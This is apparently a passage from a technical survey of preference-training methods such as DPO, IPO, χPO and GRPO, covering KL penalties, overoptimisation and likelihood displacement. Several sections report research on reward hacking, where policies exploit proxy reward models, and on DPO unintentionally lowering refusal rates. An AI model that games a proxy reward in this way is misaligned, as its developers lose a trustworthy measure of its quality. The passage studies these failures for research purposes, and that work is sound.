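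In PPO, β multiplies a KL divergence estimated from the policy's own answers, whereas in DPO it converts a shift in the log-odds between two answers, measured in nats, into a margin. To predict a choice with 88% confidence, the policy needs a margin of 2, so it has to shift the log-odds by 2/β, which is 2 nats at β = 1 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore requires a larger change to explain the same preference. A shift of 20 nats multiplies the odds by 485 million, but over a hundred tokens it takes only 0.2 nats per token.

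### The loss never looks at the policy's own answers

DPO's loss uses only the answers in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and does not constrain where the rest of the probability goes.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show this with three possible answers and two contradictory labels. One label ranks the first answer above the second, the other ranks them the opposite way, and neither includes the third. Suppose the reference model gives the answers probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. A policy that keeps these probabilities has a margin of zero on both pairs, and so does a policy that gives the first two answers 0.5% each and the third 99%. The two policies therefore have the same DPO loss, although the second is 2.2 nats from the reference model and almost always gives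 an answer that nobody has judged.

Real training might avoid such solutions even though the loss allows them. To find out, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues built a toy version of text generation, with three choices at each step, and trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. (Falling probabilities for chosen answers are a problem in their own right.)

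The loss does contain something like a KL penalty, but it works only near the start. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, write ρ for the margin divided by β and expand the loss around ρ = 0, where training begins. For DPO this gives

loss ≈ log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term rewards the policy for separating the two answers, and the squared term limits that separation. If the answers came from the current policy, the squared term would on average push in the same direction as a true KL penalty. In DPO they come from the reference model or some other source, so the match breaks down as the policy moves away from that source. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two directions in an example with four possible answers. The directions agreed closely at high β, but at low β the agreement fell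 quickly and could become negative, in which case the squared term increases the KL divergence.

### One answer always wins

DPO has a further weakness even with two answers and perfect labels. Suppose labelers prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. The DPO loss is smallest when the policy predicts exactly p, which requires a shift in log-odds of log[p/(1 − p)]/β. As p approaches 1, this shift goes to infinity. If labelers always prefer A, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β.

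This kind of certainty is common in preference data, because a pair judged by only one person has an observed win rate of 100%, however close the call was. In ordinary RLHF, the separate reward model gives some protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument that learning a reward function is an important source of regularisation, and that without it DPO may converge on a policy that always gives the same answer.

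*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) makes this argument and proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO keeps the KL penalty, with coefficient τ, but replaces the reward with the probability of beating an answer drawn from a fixed distribution. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(win probability/τ) and rescales. Because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/τ) relative to another's.

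For a pair in which A always wins, the target follows from a short calculation. If the opponent is equally likely to be A or B, and an answer beats itself half the time, A wins 75% of its comparisons and B wins 25%. The difference divided by τ is 1/(2τ), and the IPO loss is the squared distance from that target:

loss = (log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2τ))²

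Once the shift exceeds 1/(2τ), minimising the loss reduces it. The table gives the target log-odds shift, in nats, for each loss when applied to a single pair.

| Observed win rate | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5 |

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term, while IPO's preferences are bounded. The bound also limits how far IPO can correct the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 10 nats and τ is 0.1, a perfect IPO fit still leaves the rejected answer 5 nats ahead. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that zero loss guarantees the wrong ranking whenever the reference model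 favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ). IPO doesn't fix the other weakness either, because its loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. It was among the methods that moved probability to unseen sequences in the toy experiment.

### The humped curve returns

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues then measured overoptimisation in language models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

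With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO drifted less than the others at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation, which is consistent with its bounded target. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences and began to overoptimise almost at once, whereas the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The team found similar trends with a Gemma model and with a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

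The law that Gao and colleagues found for PPO, with win rate in place of gold reward, fits these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the general form of their best-of-n law, fits about equally well. The data show that win rate rises and then falls as the policy drifts, and that the square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale for measuring that drift, but they do not establish which of the two formulas is correct.

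DPO is known to amplify a preference for long answers, so the researchers tested whether length explained the decline by repeating the experiment on the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction in the objective. The curve changed shape but the decline remained, and the correction may have made it worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Length accounted for more of the variation in implicit reward in weaker models and in runs held close to the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies on the simplest features first. If so, a tight KL constraint may not keep the policy optimising for quality.

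The usual training statistics, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, win rate correlated weakly with ranking accuracy, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer who chooses a DPO checkpoint by its loss has little reason to expect the best one and needs to test the model's answers directly.

### A penalty that grows with ignorance

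In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ask whether overoptimisation is unavoidable because a fixed dataset contains too little information about the answers it leaves out, or whether the algorithm uses the data poorly. They argue that the algorithm is at fault because it relies on KL divergence, which they consider the wrong measure of how far a learned reward can be trusted.

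Suppose a reward learned from the pairs has a mean squared error of ε² on answers from the reference model. The policy gives some answers more weight than the reference model does, so errors on those answers count for more. A standard inequality limits the average error on the policy's own answers to roughly

√(C · ε²),  with C = average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over the policy's answers

C, the coverage coefficient, equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and rises with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, another measure of distance. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, and the logarithm shrinks large values. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to 10% adds about 1.1 nats of KL divergence but takes C from 1 to about 10,000. The pairs almost certainly contain no information about such an answer, and the KL penalty does little to discourage the increase.

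Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Wherever the loss has log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], χPO uses

π(y) / π_ref(y) + log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

and clips extreme values. This corresponds to penalising the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. The KL part remains because a pure χ² penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, where the derivation that DPO relies on breaks down. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). The combined penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β.

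The difference is large in the earlier example with a plain answer, a good answer and a hack. At β = 0.5, the KL-regularised optimum gives the hack 98% of the time. With the combined penalty at the same β, the optimum is 33% plain, 59% good and 8% hack. Its average true reward is 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the KL penalty at its best setting. But like the KL penalty, the combined penalty holds back rare excellent answers along with rare hacks.

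Huang and colleagues call this *pessimism*, the principle that a policy should judge its options by the worst view of them that the data support. Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy one might have wanted. For n preference pairs, the shortfall in true reward is at most on the order of

√(C* / n)

where C* is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy and the constants are left out. So χPO competes with every policy that the data cover well, whatever the data leave out. For DPO, the corresponding quantity is the coverage of the *worst* policy the model could represent, which may be astronomically large.

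Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a safe answer that the reference model gives half the time and two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless. Their example uses 1,000 pairs, a probability of 1 in 2,000 for each rare answer, and β = 0.05. If the data contain neither rare answer, the learned reward may favour the worthless one. DPO's optimum then gives the worthless answer 96% of the time, while χPO's gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99%. A larger β would prevent this failure, but DPO would then make too little use of correct rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β lets DPO learn at a rate comparable to χPO's as the dataset grows.

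The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee.
- The reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, and the model being trained is able to represent the optimal policy.
- Implicit rewards are bounded, which in practice means clipping them.
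- β suits the comparison policy. An ideal value exists, but it depends on unknown quantities and the authors don't know how to find it from data. A default choice gives a weaker bound, proportional to C* instead of its square root.

The omitted constants also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks with more data, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many pairs are enough.

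Huang and colleagues ran small experiments. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, repeated the training three times for each setting, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
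| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best settings, χPO is no better than DPO, since the gap in the first row is within the noise. It does tolerate bad settings better than DPO. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, because a given β keeps χPO much closer to the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues later tested both on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found mixed results. χPO resisted overoptimisation in summarisation and scored 6.9% to DPO's 5.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following judged by GPT-4. On the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, χPO scored 67% to DPO's 71%.

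*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) continues work on pessimism in DPO. It seeks guarantees for finite datasets using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use held-out data to set error bounds.

### Reweighting the pairs, or changing β

Nguyen and colleagues propose IS-DPO, which tries to repair the KL penalty instead of replacing it. It multiplies the loss on each pair by the ratio of policy to reference probability for both answers, up to a cap. This is importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. If there were no cap and the reference model could produce every answer the policy can, the weighted loss would equal, on average, the loss on fresh answers from the policy, and its squared term would again act as a KL penalty. The cap makes the estimate less accurate but stops a few pairs with very large weights from dominating the loss.

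They tested IS-DPO on summarisation, using a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. At β = 0.01, every earlier method except χPO overoptimised, and runs typically peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. IS-DPO stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and didn't decline. On the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74% of the time, against 71% for DPO and 58% for DPO with a length correction. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.3%, between DPO and χPO.

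IS-DPO's training halts because the answers in the dataset become less probable under the policy, so their weights shrink towards zero and the updates fade. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect for PPO's KL penalty, although IS-DPO has the practical advantage of stopping without a separate evaluation set. IS-DPO stops training from pushing probability towards answers that the dataset lacks, but it can't supply information about them.

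*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead varies β for each preference pair, in a method called ε-DPO. At each step, the method estimates how the policy would rate the two answers if its β had been slightly lower or higher. This needs no extra training, because mixing the outputs of the current policy and the reference model gives an approximation. If a lower β would separate the chosen answer from the rejected one more clearly, the method lowers β for that pair. If a higher β would do so, it raises β, and otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

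With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ε-DPO won 46.4% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.3% for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 35.6% and 26.8%. Lee and colleagues took the DPO results from another team's report. The two methods scored the same on another test, MT-Bench, with the Llama model. In dialogue experiments with a smaller Gemma model, ε-DPO reached a higher peak than DPO and had lower KL divergence than TR-DPO, a method that periodically updates the reference model.

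These gains show that one fixed β is rarely the best choice, but the reason is unclear. An earlier method, β-DPO, raises β when the margins in a batch are large, on the theory that such pairs are less informative. ε-DPO tends to do the opposite, raising β for pairs where the policy doesn't clearly separate the preferred response from the rejected one. Both beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The results are hard to explain partly because raising β in DPO reduces the policy shift needed for a given margin but also scales up each update.

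### Is a larger β safer?

Within a single DPO run, the evidence favours a higher β. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, increasing β from 0.005 to 0.05 raised DPO's win rate after one pass from 15% to 56%. Developers often follow DPO with online training, in which the policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them. A policy trained with a high β seems likely to be a safer starting point there too, because it begins closer to familiar text.

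In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite, with hacking increasing as β rose. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on general chat preferences at β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then trained each version online to answer grade-school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers. To measure hacking, they divided each reward by its value at the start of online training and added up the amounts by which the proxy exceeded the true reward during the run. The totals were 31, 43 and 146 respectively.

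They propose that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, that this narrower range of answers falls where the reward models disagree, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Only the disagreement clearly appears in the measurements, rising from 1.80 to 2.09. Entropy, which measures the variety of the output, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at every β, and the high-β policy gained a little entropy during online training. Its answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, contrary to the paper's summary of the mechanism. In the accompanying proof, entropy rises with β, which is the reverse of the proposition the proof is meant to support.

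The main result is fragile as well. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation, but three numbers fall in ascending order by chance one time in six, and the study gives no repeated runs or error bars. The penalty during online training was also proportional to β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The measure of hacking counts only positive gaps between the rewards, so the low-β run's score of 31 excludes a swing to about minus 3 million. That swing almost certainly occurred because a starting value in the denominator was close to zero. The team also fits a curve with three free constants to three points and uses it to estimate a "safe" limit of β ≈ 1.08. Such a curve can pass through almost any three rising points, and the authors accept that its perfect fit is no evidence for its shape.

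The experiment casts doubt on an assumption that had seemed too obvious to test, but it doesn't establish that conservative DPO training causes later hacking. β limits how far DPO moves the policy in response to one set of preferences, and the derivation doesn't cover what happens when training switches to a different reward. Establishing whether conservative DPO training causes later hacking would require testing more values of β, with several runs at each and the same online penalty throughout.

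## 2024 onward: how DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends only on the margin, which grows whenever the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor than the preferred answer's. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer 20%, the rejected answer 10% and all other answers together 70%. One policy changes these to 50%, 5% and 45%, and another to 10%, 1% and 89%. Both multiply the odds of preferred against rejected by five, so they have the same DPO loss, but the second halves the probability of the preferred answer.

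Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this drop *likelihood displacement*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen answers in a dataset is lower after training than before, even though the loss has gone down. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, recorded an extreme case. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs of dialogue answers and tracked the average log-probability of whole answers.

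| Passes through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold while the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 61 nats. The fall was unusually large because developers normally make far fewer than a thousand passes, but several teams had already seen the same pattern in ordinary runs. A log-probability of −247 is about one in 10^107, so the model would practically never produce that exact text. The fall still matters because it reflects changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, which affect many other answers too.

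### What the gradient guarantees

Write g_c for the gradient of log π(chosen), the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest, and g_r for the same thing for the rejected answer. The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · w · (g_c − g_r),  with w = 1 / (1 + exp(margin))

Training moves the parameters a small step η in the opposite direction, by ηβw(g_c − g_r). To a first approximation, the step changes the two log-probabilities by

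chosen: ηβw · (‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

rejected: ηβw · (g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

The first change minus the second is ηβw · ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. A small enough step on one pair therefore never shrinks that pair's margin. It does lower the chosen answer whenever

g_c·g_r > ‖g_c‖²

DPO makes the preferred answer less likely when the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Because the same parameters produce both answers, an update that lowers the probability of the rejected answer then lowers that of the preferred answer too.

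### Pairs that are too similar

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement doesn't require long answers or large datasets. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 85% to 1% at the lowest point of each run, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Using IPO, or skipping the initial training, gave similar results.

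Their explanation is based on how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden state, and scores each token by the dot product of the hidden state and that token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

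In an invented example, a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Along one direction, "Never" has the value −2, "No" has −1 and "Yes" has +1, and "No" and "Never" are otherwise identical. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, which is the direction of "Yes". If the starting probabilities are 80% for "No", 15% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", moving the hidden state 2 units in this direction changes them to 23%, 0.6% and 77%. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by a wider margin, as intended, but it usually answers "Yes".

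For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_c be the sum of the hidden states along the chosen answer and H_r the sum along the rejected one:

CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen answer, with hidden states in place of gradients. To test the CHES score, they ranked a dataset's pairs by it, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The likelihood of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in low-scoring groups. Neither the edit distance between the answers nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the fall. In many high-scoring pairs the rejected answer was longer, which fits the requirement that it have the longer gradient.

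The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each model write two answers to every prompt, and used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model learned to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Refusal rates also fell when the team trained separately on pairs of compliant answers.

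### Pushing down what was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation of where the lost probability goes. A language model converts token scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A training step that pushes one token down lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gains the most, often at the expense of tokens that were not in the training examples. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

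The table shows two large steps of this kind on four tokens, both from the same starting point. The first pushes down the least likely token, and the second pushes down the most likely one.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87.6% | 48.4% |
| B | 19% | 8.6% | 35.0% |
| C | 10% | 3.8% | 15.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

When the step pushes down token D, D loses less than one percentage point, but A gains almost 18 points, nearly all of them from B and C. If the chosen answer begins with B, that answer becomes less likely. If the step pushes down A instead, the probability A loses is spread among the other tokens.

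This is one reason the source of the rejected answer matters. Answers sampled from the current policy tend to be likely under it, but an answer from a person or another model may be very unlikely, and lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer causes the most squeezing.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which offsets some of this. At the first token where the two answers differ, the upward and downward pushes cancel on the scores of all other tokens. After that point, the rejected answer's tokens get only the downward push. Because the model's parameters are shared across contexts, this also affects similar contexts, including those in the chosen answer.

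The weight w reduces the push as the margin grows, but slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, w is still 12% after the policy separates a pair by 20 nats. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives", where the loss is small but the push against the rejected answer is still too strong.

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. Almost all of them fell during DPO. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. These tokens are not necessarily good ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest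 that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens helps explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

Later work often treats squeezing and displacement as the same thing. One example is *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, which traces the effect to directions of high curvature in the space of token scores. But squeezing alone can't explain the experiment with "No" and "Never". Squeezing should have made "No" more likely, because it was already the most likely token at 85%, but its probability fell almost to zero. The similarity account explains that result and can be used to identify risky pairs in advance. Squeezing better explains why text unrelated to either answer also loses probability.

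### When the fall does harm

Some loss of probability is normal. The average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers sampled from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive. So if both answers in every pair came from the reference model, training can raise the average log-probability of the chosen answers only by lowering that of the rejected answers at least as much.

The effect of displacement depends on which answers gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as lowercase "yes" gained the most. A request for a short poem also has many good answers, so making one less likely does little harm. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so if a correct solution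 loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it. Making a refusal less likely is risky because the nearest alternative may be compliance.

A drop in the chosen answer's probability is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has got worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 to summarise Reddit posts with DPO in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. After one pass through the data, many chosen summaries had become less likely, but the trained model's summaries still won 51.8% of comparisons with the starting model's, as judged by GPT-4. After four passes, they won only 34.7%. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% lost more probability in every later pass.

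### Strengthening the push towards the chosen answer

Suppose a method multiplies the push towards the chosen answer by a and the push away from the rejected one by b. The chosen answer then falls when

g_c·g_r > (a/b) · ‖g_c‖²

In DPO, a and b are equal. Several remedies increase a/b, which makes this condition harder to meet.

The simplest fix adds −λ · log π(chosen) to the loss, the same term developers use to train a model to imitate example answers. This makes a/b equal to 1 + λ/(βw). Because λ is constant, the added term has more relative influence as w shrinks. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a/b is 21 at the start of training and about 1,000 once w has fallen to 1%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that a low λ may not stop the preferred answer's probability from falling, while a high λ can pull the policy far from the reference model.

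In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals. But a model can still lose accuracy even when the chosen answers stay likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used the term with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and at least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely, but accuracy on one task fell by 30 points. Yuan ran no comparison without the term, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

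DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when it is needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

β · λ · max(0, log[π_ref(chosen) / π(chosen)])

While the chosen answer is below its reference probability, a/b is 1 + λ. The penalty also reduces the margin, so w stays larger and the model keeps learning from the pair. Once the chosen answer returns to its reference probability, the method is ordinary DPO again. The penalty adds another coefficient to tune.

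*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on grade-school mathematics problems, with five runs of each method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The variant listed as DPOP, the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive, got 53.6% of the problems right, compared with 49.8% for DPO. The difference had a p-value of 0.019, which isn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

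*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different remedy. It leaves the loss on the pair unchanged and adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model would produce by always taking its most likely token. Squeezing concentrates probability on this kind of answer, and pushing down a likely answer should spread that probability out, as with token A in the table. The penalized answer may be a good one, so a gate controls when the penalty applies.

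### Removing or reusing similar pairs

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged and removes the pairs for which g_c·g_r is large. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than DPO on the full set with an added likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusals fell again. With more varied data, in which many different models had written the answers and people had labelled them, the chosen answers became more likely without any filtering.

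The drawback of filtering is that it discards data, at least 85% of the pairs in this experiment. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, argue that similar pairs still contain useful information and that the problem is following the gradient of the DPO loss on them. Their method, ComPO, tries small random changes to the model, checks whether each one makes both the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. A change that makes both answers less likely fails the check, so the method doesn't reward displacement. They report improvements over existing direct methods on models from five families.

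### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss. They replace it with an f-divergence, which measures distance by averaging a function f(t) over the reference model's answers, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y). The KL divergence is the case f(t) = t · log t. The resulting loss uses the slope f′(t) where DPO uses log t. χPO, described earlier as a remedy for overoptimisation, belongs to this family, with slope t + log t.

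The argument for changing f starts from a proof by Pipano and colleagues that DPO's loss also follows from a defective objective, in which the penalty applies only to the answers in the dataset. The function t · log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so the penalty in that objective is smallest when the dataset's answers have about 37% of their reference probability. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as theirs, every optimal policy lowers their probabilities to that level or below. Avoiding this requires an f whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. Such a function is called *displacement-resistant*, although nobody has proved that the condition is sufficient.

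SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1 and slope (log t)/t. Compared with DPO, this divides β by t, so a chosen answer that falls to half its reference probability has twice the effective β. The effective β also rises for the rejected answer, usually by more, because its probability usually falls further. As it falls, the margin grows much faster than in DPO. With β = 0.01 and the chosen answer still at its reference probability, a rejected answer at a thousandth of its reference probability gives a DPO margin of 0.07, and w is still 48%. The SquaredPO margin is 69, and the update has practically stopped. Much of the protection therefore resembles early stopping applied to each pair separately.

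The results fit this reading. On the Reddit summaries, SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but did not improve much on the starting model, with win rates against it of 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% after one, two and four passes. Chosen answers still lost probability, but less than under DPO, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling. Pipano and colleagues ran the main comparison on one model and one dataset, using typical DPO settings that they hadn't tuned for SquaredPO.

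### Weakening the push against the rejected answer

The remaining approach reduces b. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio in the margin by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on s, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives the rejected answer's tokens:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (s − 0.10)))

The gate is near 1 when the rejected answer is likely and falls to 0.007 as s approaches zero. Since a/b is 1/gate, it can rise to about 150. At that point the push towards the chosen answer is almost all that remains, so the method is close to plain imitation of chosen answers. Another version sets the gate from the least likely tenth of the tokens, because an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens.

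*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also scales down the rejected term, but starts once the margin reaches a target that increases with answer length. The method is designed for models that describe images. Both descriptions in a pair often name the same objects correctly, so pushing down the rejected one also suppresses those correct words.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The table gives changes in log-probability, in nats, from the start of preference training. "Extended fine-tuning" is Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which first trains the model to imitate both chosen and rejected answers so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected term equally for every pair, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

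| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gating produces a smaller gap, 8.5 nats instead of 14.5. That doesn't seem to have made the answers worse, since Mouiche and Bahi report that the judge models consistently favoured the gated versions. These measurements are only a loose guide to quality. Extended fine-tuning didn't improve the likelihood of the chosen answers here, yet in Ren and Sutherland's own test, ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO 69% of the time after four passes.

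Cal-DPO gets most of the same benefit without a gate, but it may be harder to train. In the comparison of DPO variants on mathematics problems, its accuracy was 2.4 points above DPO's, but its loss ended between 10 and 45, which *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* classes as pathological.

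## 2024 to 2025: GRPO moves the KL penalty into the loss, and others remove it

Unlike DPO, GRPO trains the policy on answers the policy has just generated, as PPO does. It differs from PPO by dropping the value function and moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. Moving the penalty changed its effect. In early 2025, several teams removed the penalty. Later that year, researchers showed that many runs that kept it did not compute the intended penalty.

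### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each question (64 in this case).
2. A reward model scores every answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which applies to every token in the answer.
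4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, with clipping as in PPO.
5. A separate term in the loss penalises the estimated KL divergence from the reference model at each token.

Training maximises the average of this quantity, first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers:

min[ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A] − β · (KL estimate)

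Here A is the advantage, the ratio is the new token probability divided by the old one, as in PPO, and ε sets the width of the clipping band. The DeepSeek team made only one update per batch of answers, so clipping had no effect and the KL term was the only explicit limit on drift.

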